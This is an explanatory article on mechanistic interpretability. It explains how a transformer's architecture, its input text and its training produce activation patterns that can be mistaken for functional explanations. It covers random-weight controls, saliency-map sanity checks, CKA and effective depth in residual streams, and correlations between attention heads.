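# Telling architectural correlations from functional explanations in mechanistic interpretability

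## Architecture, input and learned computation as sources of a pattern

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network computes its output. They record its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input), look for patterns in them, and propose what each pattern does. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. All of it faces the difficulty that some patterns would appear in the activations even if the network had learned nothing, because the network's architecture or the input text produces them.

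Brain imaging ran into a related problem earlier. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel (a small cube of the scanned volume) for a difference between the photo periods and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight voxels would be expected to pass by chance, and neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so a small cluster is unsurprising. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much looser threshold. Many laboratories skipped that correction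 at the time. For the journal version, Bennett and colleagues checked 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 193 had used it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a transformer language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence at every layer, and reduced the averages to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Some components correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05. A simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

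The correlations have the same explanation as the salmon result. With enough tests, some will succeed by chance, and the paper does not expect these to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives every word its own fixed vector, so the average over a sentence retains some information about which words occurred. A word like "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews, and the classifier learned that association from the labels, while the network only scrambled the text in a consistent way.

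### The parts of a transformer

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the transformer in the form that interpretability researchers use. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two modules, attention and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$:

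$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Neither step overwrites the stream. Unrolling the equations gives the embedding plus everything that earlier modules have added:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. The query at position $t$ and the key at position $t'$ give a score, and the softmax function turns all the scores for $t$ into positive weights that sum to one:

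$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at $t$. Since the weights must sum to one, the head has to give weight to some token at every position, even when no other token is relevant. Unlike BERT, models that generate text from left to right also apply a causal mask, which sets the weight on all later tokens to zero. This makes the first token the only one visible from every position.

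The MLP works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ maps the vector to a higher dimension, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function (in the original transformer, it sets negative numbers to zero) and $W_2$ maps the vector back to its original dimension. Normalisation steps, which the equations above leave out, keep the vectors at a standard scale. The unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction.

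Training changes the matrices and other parameters. The additions, softmax, mask and rescaling are in place before training starts, and they shape the activations of a random network as much as those of a trained one.

### The main methods

A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. The property might be a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract.

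A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ holds their strengths, and the second term pushes most strengths to zero. Each unit of the autoencoder is a latent, and researchers usually name a latent after whatever the texts that activate it most have in common.

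A circuit is a subset of a network's components, along with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The components can be whole attention heads and MLPs, or finer units such as SAE latents.

Researchers intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and measuring the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, an average or some other neutral value. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another run, such as a run on a slightly different sentence.

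### Four sources of a pattern

A pattern found with any of these methods may come from the architecture, the input text, the optimiser or the learned computation, and often from several of these.

Neighbouring layers in the residual stream hold nearly the same sum, so their activations tend to resemble each other. This resemblance is a simple example of an architecture-induced correlation, a statistical pattern that the model's structure produces regardless of what the weights have learned.

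The sentiment information in the random BERT came from the input. Much grammatical information can also come from the input. For example, "the" is almost always an article, so a probe can identify the part of speech of many words as long as different words have different vectors. Regularities in text, such as word frequency and the tendency of related words to occur together, also leave traces in the activations of any network that processes it.

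The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, is a source of patterns that is easier to overlook. The simplified equations above do not single out any coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space, and the matrices to match, gives the same model, so a coordinate should mean no more than a random direction does. In real models, however, some coordinates stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales the update for each parameter separately and so ties training to the coordinate axes. Such patterns are absent from a random network and present in a trained one, as the trace of a learned computation would be, so the comparison with random weights, one of the controls discussed below, cannot tell the two apart.

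*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) traces a pattern to learned computation in TabPFN-3, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In the trained model, the effective dimensionality of the activations (roughly, the number of directions over which they spread) grows through the early part of the network and then shrinks, on every dataset tested. The paper repeats the measurement with random weights in only the 24 central blocks, keeping the trained embedding and decoder, and then with random weights everywhere. The curve is flat both times. The rise and fall therefore requires the trained blocks, since neither the architecture nor the trained embedding produces it alone. The randomised versions do not show whether TabPFN-3's predictions depend on this pattern.

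The same comparison can also be quantitative. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses activations from small language models to predict recorded human brain responses to language. It uses matched random-weight models as a reference to measure how much training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer that splits the text, and the readout that the researchers fit on top. According to the paper, readers can make too much of the absolute scores without such a reference.

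### What a functional explanation claims

A functional explanation is a claim that a component computes something and that the model's output depends on that computation. A correlation alone supports neither part of the claim, though it may be a good reason to investigate further.

Induction heads, a running example in the work of Barez and colleagues, illustrate how much a functional explanation adds to a description of an attention pattern. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that can exploit the repetition should predict C. In small models, researchers found a head that, at the second B, attends strongly to C, the token after the earlier B. This observation describes the attention pattern. The functional explanation also covers how the pattern arises and what it is for. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the residual stream at C contains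 a record that B came just before. The later head's query at the second B matches that record, and the head then raises the score of C as the next token.

This account predicts that removing either the later head or the earlier head it depends on should make the model worse at continuing repeated sequences. The attention pattern alone does not support that prediction. Ablation experiments in attention-only models support the causal role of induction heads, and circuit analysis supports their dependence on the earlier heads. Induction heads also appear abruptly during training, just as the model gets sharply better at using its context. That timing is suggestive, but it is again a correlation, and the ablations are stronger evidence.

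Barez and colleagues distinguish two causal tests. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit runs on activations from a corrupted input. Small circuits rarely pass both tests in full, and according to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. They recommend running the same ablation on random components of matched size, since removing almost any part of a network does some damage. They list the lack of such baselines among the field's persistent problems.

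Even a successful intervention can fit several explanations. If two pathways can each produce the behaviour alone, a circuit that contains either one will look sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a failure of identifiability, which requires that the available evidence fit only one explanation, and describes it as the deepest of four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong. Another is estimation error, which includes results that change with the random seed or lack a correction for multiple tests. A third is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. The last is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims, as when a researcher treats a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes the property. The random-BERT demonstration combines estimation error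 with this mismatch. Better statistics would remove the stray correlations, but being able to decode sentiment from the network still would not show that the network computes it.

### The saliency-map test

Work on image classifiers did much to establish the practice of checking an explanation against a random network. By the late 2010s researchers had dozens of methods for drawing saliency maps, which are heat maps over an image that mark the pixels most relevant to the classifier's decision. The simplest method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. People judged the maps largely by eye, so a map that traced the outline of a bird looked like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

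In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed randomising a network's weights and checking whether its saliency maps change. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should degrade as the learned weights are replaced. They started at the output end of Inception v3, an image classifier, and reinitialised one block after another until no learned weights remained. At each stage they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. They also ran the test on smaller networks and with one layer randomised at a time.

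Maps from the plain gradient differed between the trained and random networks, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map for both networks. Guided GradCAM multiplies GradCAM maps by Guided Backpropagation maps, so its results also barely changed.

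With two other popular methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the signed values of the new and original maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An analyst who looked only at the picture would have missed the change. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input image or something close to it, so the image shows through whatever the gradient is.

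A second test kept the same training procedure but shuffled the labels, so the network had to memorise arbitrary answers. It reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the effect to the architecture. They analyzed a network that slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Each position in the 3×3 block around a pixel adds one of the nine weights in $w$ to that pixel's gradient if the filter's result there is positive, and nothing otherwise. In a uniform patch of the image, the filter's results all have the same sign, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the signs differ between positions and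 the gradient changes. The saliency map therefore outlines objects even when $w$ is random. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly like several of the saliency maps.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, later used saliency as a case study in how researchers can mislead themselves. Gradients emphasise edges, and people find edges meaningful, so saliency maps matched human expectations whether or not they reflected the model. They attributed much of the problem to researchers not stating explicit hypotheses and the results that would count against them.

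The random network in this test is a null model, a comparison system that keeps chosen properties of the original but lacks the mechanism the researcher claims to have found. A random-weight network keeps the architecture but loses everything that training put into the weights. The network trained on shuffled labels also keeps the optimiser and the images, losing only the relation between image and label, so it is the closer comparison for patterns that training produces regardless of the task. The right null model depends on the claim, and a formal test needs many random draws from it to show how much the result varies by chance.

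### Architectural effects that training puts to use

A pattern that survives randomisation can still be useful to the network. Adebayo and colleagues point out that random networks produce non-trivial representations. Earlier researchers had found that untrained networks can supply workable features for classification, and that a randomly initialised network fitted to one damaged image can remove noise or fill in missing parts, with no other training data. The architecture biases the network towards some solutions even before training, and an explanation that depends on the architecture alone may correctly describe that bias.

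Trained transformers use regularities that their architecture produces. The residual stream makes neighbouring layers similar in any transformer, and the earlier head in an induction circuit uses it to pass information about the preceding token to the later head. The causal mask makes the first token's position special before training begins, and trained heads place much of their attention on that token when they have little to add to the residual stream.

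A network with random weights would show the similarity between layers and the special position of the first token, but not the function they serve in a trained model. So when a pattern looks the same in the trained and random networks, the researcher no longer has evidence that training produced it, and still has to intervene on the trained model to find out whether the model relies on it.

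## Correlations between layers and heads that share a residual stream

Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the same vector, so the activations after layers 31 and 32 share the outputs of the first 31 layers. A short calculation shows that this overlap alone produces enough similarity to be mistaken for evidence that the later layers do very little.

### Similarity from addition alone

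Researchers often compare layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for this purpose. Suppose the matrix $H_\ell$ holds the activations of layer $\ell$, with one row per input, and that each column has a mean of zero. The CKA of two layers is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_\ell, H_m) = \frac{\lVert H_m^\top H_\ell \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_\ell^\top H_\ell \rVert_F \, \lVert H_m^\top H_m \rVert_F}$$

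where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if no coordinate of one layer correlates with any coordinate of the other, and 1 if the two matrices differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated this score for a deliberately simple network. Its residual stream starts at zero, every layer adds an update with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and no two updates correlate with each other. The state after layer $\ell$ is a sum of $\ell$ updates, so its covariance is $\ell\Sigma$. The state after a later layer $m$ contains the same $\ell$ updates plus $m-\ell$ new ones. The new ones correlate with nothing in layer $\ell$, so the covariance between the two states is also $\ell\Sigma$. Therefore

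$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_\ell, h_m) = \frac{\lVert \ell\Sigma \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \ell\Sigma \rVert_F \, \lVert m\Sigma \rVert_F} = \frac{\ell}{m}.$$

Layers 31 and 32 score 0.97, although the update from layer 32 is unrelated to everything before it. The cosine similarity between the two layers' vectors for a single input is even higher. When all updates have equal length and are at right angles to each other, it is $\sqrt{\ell/m}$, which for these two layers is $\sqrt{31/32} \approx 0.98$.

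The formula also produces a pattern across depth. Layers 1 and 9 score 0.11, while layers 24 and 32, which are just as far apart, score 0.75. Every layer in this network adds the same amount, but a heat map of the whole network would show a large block of similar layers near the output. A researcher might wrongly conclude that most of the computation happens before those layers.

Gahtan and colleagues condense such a heat map into a single number, the effective depth. They define it through the average score at each distance between layers, which for a network with $L$ layers comes to

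$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{\ell,m} \mathrm{CKA}(H_\ell, H_m)}$$

where the sum runs over every entry in the $L \times L$ table of CKA scores. The result is $L$ if all the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. In the simple network, the scores between layer $m$ and the layers before it add up to $(1+2+\dots+(m-1))/m = (m-1)/2$, and the total over all pairs is $L(L-1)/4$. Counting each pair twice and adding the $L$ ones on the diagonal gives $L(L+1)/2$, so

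$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

The effective depth is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.98 for 100 layers. It stays below 2 for any number of layers, even if every layer adds something new.

Gahtan and colleagues used artificial data to show that the measure is itself biased. It returned 99.6% of the full depth for 32 states built to be orthogonal across layers. For independent random states it returned only about 26%, because CKA between unrelated random matrices stays above zero unless the inputs greatly outnumber the dimensions. With 10,000 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, two unrelated layers had a CKA of 0.093.

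### Effective depth in sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues then measured sixteen open language models on 10,000 passages of web text, averaging each layer's activations over the tokens of a passage. Fifteen fell below the $2L/(L+1)$ reference, by 32–44% in the Qwen3.5 family, 40–41% in OLMo-2, 23–28% in Pythia, and 21–24% in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Only Gemma-3-12b was above it, by about 17%. In most of these models, the states at different layers are therefore even more alike than accumulation requires.

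To find out why, the researchers replaced the simple reference with versions fitted to each model. One version used the measured sizes of the updates and the initial embedding but still assumed that the updates were uncorrelated. The effective depths of all sixteen models remained below it. Another version also used the measured similarity between updates, and all sixteen were above it. The table gives the figures for five of the models, with a positive gap meaning that the model's effective depth is below the reference.

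| Model | Layers | Effective depth | $2L/(L+1)$ | Gap | Gap, sizes and embedding matched | Gap, update similarity also matched | Gap to $2L/(L+1)$, tokens normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | +26% | +42% | −37% | +42% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.14 | 1.94 | +41% | +68% | −7% | +41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.48 | 1.94 | +24% | +41% | −40% | +41% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.29 | 1.96 | −17% | +49% | −89% | +34% |
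| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.35 | 1.97 | +31% | +69% | −28% | +44% |

Correlated updates account for the gap, and in models such as Llama they predict a larger gap than the one measured. The fitted reference uses only average similarities, so it misses some of the variety in the real states.

A few extreme values could also distort the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at the first token is up to 310 times as long as those at other positions, so it can dominate an average over tokens. Many trained models develop such massive activations. When the researchers scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, Llama's gap rose from 24% to 41%, and Gemma moved below the reference. All sixteen models were below the reference with this scaling, and also when the researchers instead removed the largest principal component from each layer. Using only the second token of each passage left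 fifteen below it, with the six-layer Pythia-70M as the exception. The size of the gap was less stable than its sign, and for Qwen3.5-9B it fell from 41% to 16% when only the second token was used.

These results don't show that training caused the gap. Random-weight versions of the same architectures had similarly low effective depths, and five random seeds gave almost identical values. Multiplying the published ratios by the number of layers gives an effective depth of about 1.2 for a random OLMo-2-7B, close to that of the trained model. Training moved Llama-3.1-8B from about 1.1 to 1.5 and Qwen3.5-4B from 1.5 to 1.1. Gahtan and colleagues emphasise that the ratio of effective to nominal depth differs by at most 0.018 between trained and random models. But in a 32-layer model, identical states would give a ratio of 0.031 and uncorrelated updates 0.061, so a difference of 0.018 is considerable.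 Architecture and initialisation keep the effective depth low, and training shifts it within that low range.

Layers with random weights probably have correlated updates because they read nearly the same input. Two updates count as uncorrelated in the reference only if neither can be linearly predicted from the other, even in part. Two random matrices can send the same input in unrelated directions, but their outputs still fail this condition because each can largely be predicted from the other.

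The researchers also altered the residual connection in 12-layer character-level models trained on Shakespeare, multiplying the existing stream by a factor $\gamma$ before each addition. Reducing $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.75 left the effective depth at about 1.1. At 0.25 it rose to 3.2, but the model predicted characters no better than guessing from their overall frequencies. The difference in effective depth was already present at initialisation, before training could fail, which supports the residual connection as a cause. The experiment used only two or three seeds per setting, and no model with a higher effective depth trained successfully, so it cannot show whether a working transformer could have a much greater effective depth.

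### Whether similar layers are redundant

The simple network has an effective depth below 2, yet removing any of its layers would delete information that no other layer supplies. An effective depth of 1.5 therefore does not mean that a model uses one and a half layers. Researchers have to remove a layer from a trained model to learn whether the model needs it.

Gahtan and colleagues skipped layers in Llama-3.1-8B, starting with those whose output had the highest cosine similarity to their input. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 4.6 to 5.8 with two of the 32 layers skipped, to 10.0 with four and to 56.1 with eight. In the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B, skipping two layers raised it from 6.5 to 17.9. When they instead chose layers by their individual effect on effective depth, skipping two raised Llama's perplexity to 662. Similarity between a layer's input and output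 is therefore somewhat useful for choosing which layers to skip, but effective depth is of very little use.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined what the later layers contribute, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths word problems. They first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the stream it joins. The architecture itself causes some decline in this ratio with depth. Normalisation gives every layer an input of standard size, so at initialisation the updates have about the same expected length while the stream keeps growing. In the simple network, the ratio would fall gradually, as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In Llama, it stayed fairly steady through the first half and then dropped sharply near the middle, where the updates also changed from mostly opposing the existing stream to mostly reinforcing it. Accumulation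 alone predicts neither the sharp drop nor the change from opposing to reinforcing.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time, ran the rest of the model on the altered stream, and measured how much each later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates, yet these layers mattered as much as earlier ones for the model's prediction at the current token. In a variant, they skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and does not produce intermediate results for later use.

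Interventions support that functional claim, though on few examples. The experiments test separately whether a layer affects the current prediction, whether later layers build on it, and whether later tokens depend on it, while a similarity score merges these effects. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same layer-skipping procedure to models trained on protein sequences and reports CKA separately.

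Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used later layers more for harder maths problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. This seems to depend on training, since smaller models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a calculation. Their evidence that deep models merely spread the same computation as shallow ones over more layers is less direct. They fitted linear maps from the layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. This is again a correlation between activations, and two models can represent the same text similarly without processing it in the same steps.

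### Nearly linear steps between layers

Accumulation also affects claims about how simple a layer's computation is. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested how well a linear map can turn one layer's activations $X$ into the next layer's activations $Y$. After centering both and scaling them to unit size, they calculated

$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y} \rVert_F^2$$

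where $A$ can be any square matrix. The score was close to 1 in every decoder they tested, with a headline value of 0.99.

A residual network can reach this value even when its layers are very nonlinear. Since $Y$ is $X$ plus an update, the identity map already predicts most of $Y$, and only the part of the update that a linear map cannot predict from $X$ counts as error. If the update is a tenth as long as the stream and has no linear relation to it, the score is $1 - 0.01/1.01$, which is again 0.99. The score also depends on squared lengths, so a few tokens with very large vectors can dominate it.

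Razzhigaev and colleagues recognised the first problem, noting that the layers' outputs are small compared with the stream. When they repeated the test on the difference between successive layers, the score fell significantly. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that linear maps left 30–60% of the variance in BERT's MLP terms unexplained, depending on the layer, which gives an idea of how nonlinear such updates can be.

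Some of the remaining variation comes from training. The linearity of the full stream fell during pretraining, while fine-tuning made the updates more linear in all seven models that Razzhigaev and colleagues tested. They also pretrained small models with a penalty for differences in direction between successive layers. The penalty made neighbouring states more similar but the layers less linear, so greater similarity between states does not imply more linear processing between them. With the penalty, the larger model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1.

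### Patterns that the residual connection does not carry

In GPT-2, the residual connection preserves very little of the initial embedding's direction. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) fed the model random tokens and compared its activations across layers. The embedding (layer 0) had a cosine similarity close to zero with every later layer. The average vector was 10.9 times its initial length after the first layer and 110 times its initial length at the end.

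These figures are consistent with simple addition. If the first update is at right angles to the embedding and makes the vector 10.9 times as long, the cosine similarity should be $1/10.9$, or 0.09. The embedding is still part of the sum, but the first layer's output is much larger. The result $\ell/m$ depends on the assumption that updates are equal in size, which is far from true of GPT-2's first layer.

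Song and Zhong averaged GPT-2's activations over many texts and found that the averages for successive positions traced a smooth curve in a few dimensions, at layer 0 and at most later layers. They argue that residual connections cannot fully explain why this pattern persists, because so little of layer 0 remains in later states. The first layer must at least amplify the positional pattern or write it again in other directions. A near-zero cosine between layer 0 and later states is consistent with both possibilities, because a rotated copy of a pattern has the same shape but may not overlap with the original.

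The direction changes much more slowly among later layers. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between consecutive layers of OPT-175B, another language model, from the second layer on, with the largest change in the first. They attribute this to residual connections. If every layer's update were the same size and orthogonal to the others, the similarity would be only 0.82 between layers 2 and 3, and would not reach 0.99 until about layer 50. The early layers of OPT-175B must therefore add updates that are small compared with the stream or that point along it. The residual connection makes high similarity possible, but the exact value depends on what the layers write.

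Comparing CKA with cosine similarity can show whether layers rotate the residual stream, because rotation changes cosine similarity but not CKA. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) found that the two measures followed the same trend across the layers of an image transformer. They infer that the layers hardly rotate the representation, and they attribute this to the residual connections. They also examined this explanation by training simpler networks with and without residual connections.

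### Comparing updates with accumulated states

A natural response to these problems is to compare what each layer adds. In image networks, measuring layers before the residual addition rather than after it can reverse the conclusion about whether they are similar. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) applied CKA to ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections. Neighbouring layers were similar after the residual addition, but layers inside the blocks, before the addition, were similar to little except themselves. *Exploring Transformer Placement in Variational Autoencoders for Tabular Data Generation* (2026) traces the effect through a single transformer block, where normalisation and attention lower the similarity to the block's input and adding the input back raises it.

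Language models show a weaker contrast. Gahtan and colleagues calculated effective depth from the updates of six models, and in most cases the values were only modestly higher than those for the states. In Llama-3.1-8B the two were nearly equal, and the updates of neighbouring layers had an average CKA of 0.81. Subtracting the previous state removes the sum that layers have in common, but each layer still computes its update from that sum. Updates suit questions about what a layer contributes, while states suit questions about what the next layer receives, because that layer reads the accumulated sum.

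Sharing a residual stream can also affect the weights. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the weight matrices of adjacent layers align on the side that connects to the residual stream, both in a small transformer trained for the purpose and in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer's weights are initialised independently, so the alignment must develop during training. A comparison with random weights would therefore classify the alignment as learned, although the paper links it to the residual connections.

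### Heads with a common input

Attention heads in the same layer read the same residual stream. If two of them produce large outputs on the same tokens, they may belong to the same mechanism, or each may be responding separately to something in the input.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Transformer Connectomics*, which adapts methods from brain-network research to attention heads. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token, then correlated these signals across heads. They call the result functional connectivity, a neuroscience term that refers to correlated activity and does not imply a functional explanation. They report that the common input inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude.

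Their main control is partial correlation, which measures how far two signals still vary together after a regression removes what each has in common with a third. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between heads $i$ and $j$, and $r_{is}$ and $r_{js}$ are their correlations with the shared signal $s$, then

$$r_{ij\cdot s} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{is}\,r_{js}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{is}^2)(1-r_{js}^2)}}.$$

If two heads each correlate at 0.7 with a variable $s$ and at 0.49 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for $s$ is zero, so $s$ accounts for all of the correlation between them. Li and colleagues used the length of the layer-0 residual stream at each token as $s$.

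The researchers tested the method on a case where they could predict the result from the architecture. Llama-3.1-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares key and value matrices. Each layer has 32 query heads in eight groups of four. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that heads in the same group would be more strongly correlated than heads in different groups of the same layer. On about 50,000 tokens of text, the average magnitude of the partial correlation was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between them.

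They assessed the difference with a permutation test, randomly reassigning the labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference would arise by chance. The resulting differences averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.003, while the observed difference was 0.184. Both kinds of pair come from the same layer, so the residual stream that the whole layer reads cannot explain why one kind correlates more strongly.

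The shared matrices could straightforwardly explain the correlation. Heads in a group average the same value vectors, so a token with a large value vector can raise all four outputs together. They also share keys, which makes their attention patterns more likely to overlap. But each head has its own query and output matrices, so the size of the effect was not certain in advance. Li and colleagues present the result as proof that their method recovers known architecture. For a researcher looking for heads that cooperate on a task, the same correlation is a confound, and a pair from one group needs to be more correlated than is typical of that group to suggest cooperation. Measuring a Llama with random weights, which would have the same sharing, would show how much of the 0.184 exists before training.

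The researchers did run a random-weight control on GPT-2 Small, which has no grouped heads. They used an algorithm to divide the heads into communities by their correlations, then compared these with a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. The circuit contains 26 heads in seven roles and identifies which person in a sentence receives something. Agreement between communities and roles, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for partial correlations in the trained model and 0.05 in the random one. Shuffling the role labels among the 26 heads gave an average score of about 0.17, which is well above the random model's score. The trained model's score was still clearly higher than chance ($p = 0.002$).

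Part of that agreement may come from depth. Heads with the same role in this circuit tend to be in the same or nearby layers, and heads in a layer correlate because they share an input. Shuffling the labels freely breaks both the link between role and layer and any link between role and activity. Shuffling labels only among heads at similar depths would be a stricter test.

Li and colleagues describe other permutation tests that destroy different kinds of structure. One scrambles the timing of each head's signal while preserving its frequency spectrum, which breaks every relationship between heads. A correlation stronger than this baseline shows that heads vary together, but a common input alone would produce that. Another swaps connections in the correlation network while keeping the number of connections per head, to test whether the communities are more distinct than those counts would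 produce. A third permutes the heads within each layer before recomputing how strongly their weights connect.

### Limits of regressing out a shared signal

Partial correlation removes only what the chosen signal captures. The length of the embedding is one number per token, while the stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. Suppose two heads respond to quotation marks and correlate at 0.8 with each other, but each correlates at only 0.1 with embedding length. Their partial correlation is still 0.80, even if neither affects the other. Partial correlation can also fail to remove nonlinear effects of length and signals that earlier layers add after the embedding. The partial correlations for Llama-3.1-8B still show the layers as bands of stronger correlation.

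Regression can also create patterns. Brain imaging researchers have long debated whether subtracting the whole brain's average signal produces artificial negative correlations. Partly because of this concern, Li and colleagues set negative values to zero before looking for communities.

To compare layers, *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) measures how similar each pair of inputs is before they enter the network, regresses this out of each layer's similarity matrix, and applies a version of CKA to what remains. This can reduce the similarity between layers that comes from the data. The result depends on how the researcher measures similarity between inputs, and the method does not remove similarity that arises because the residual stream carries what an early layer computes to later layers.

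Regressing out more of the residual stream would not show whether a correlation between attention heads is architectural or functional. The stream is a confounder because many heads read from it, but it is also the only route by which a head in one layer can influence a head in another. A regression that removed everything in the stream would also remove that influence. For two heads in the same layer, it would leave nothing to correlate, because the stream at the positions they can attend to completely determines their outputs.

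An intervention can test whether a later layer depends on an earlier one or both merely respond to the same text. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, left the layers in between as they were, and measured how much the later layer's update changed. If both layers merely responded to the same text, the update would not change. When the researchers looked only at effects on later tokens in Llama 3.1 70B, a small number of layer pairs stood out, some of them far apart in the network.

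## Geometry produced by high dimension, whitening and normalisation

Researchers also compare activations by the angle between them. They tend to read a small angle as a sign that two tokens or concepts are related, and a right angle as a sign that they are independent. Either reading needs a baseline, because in thousands of dimensions two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles.

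### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. This coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the vector's $n$ coordinates add up to one, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/n$. Because the mean is 0, this average is the variance, and the standard deviation is its square root.

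Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, has a residual stream of width 2,048, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022. About 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. A set of 593 random directions contains 175,528 pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be only about 0.1.

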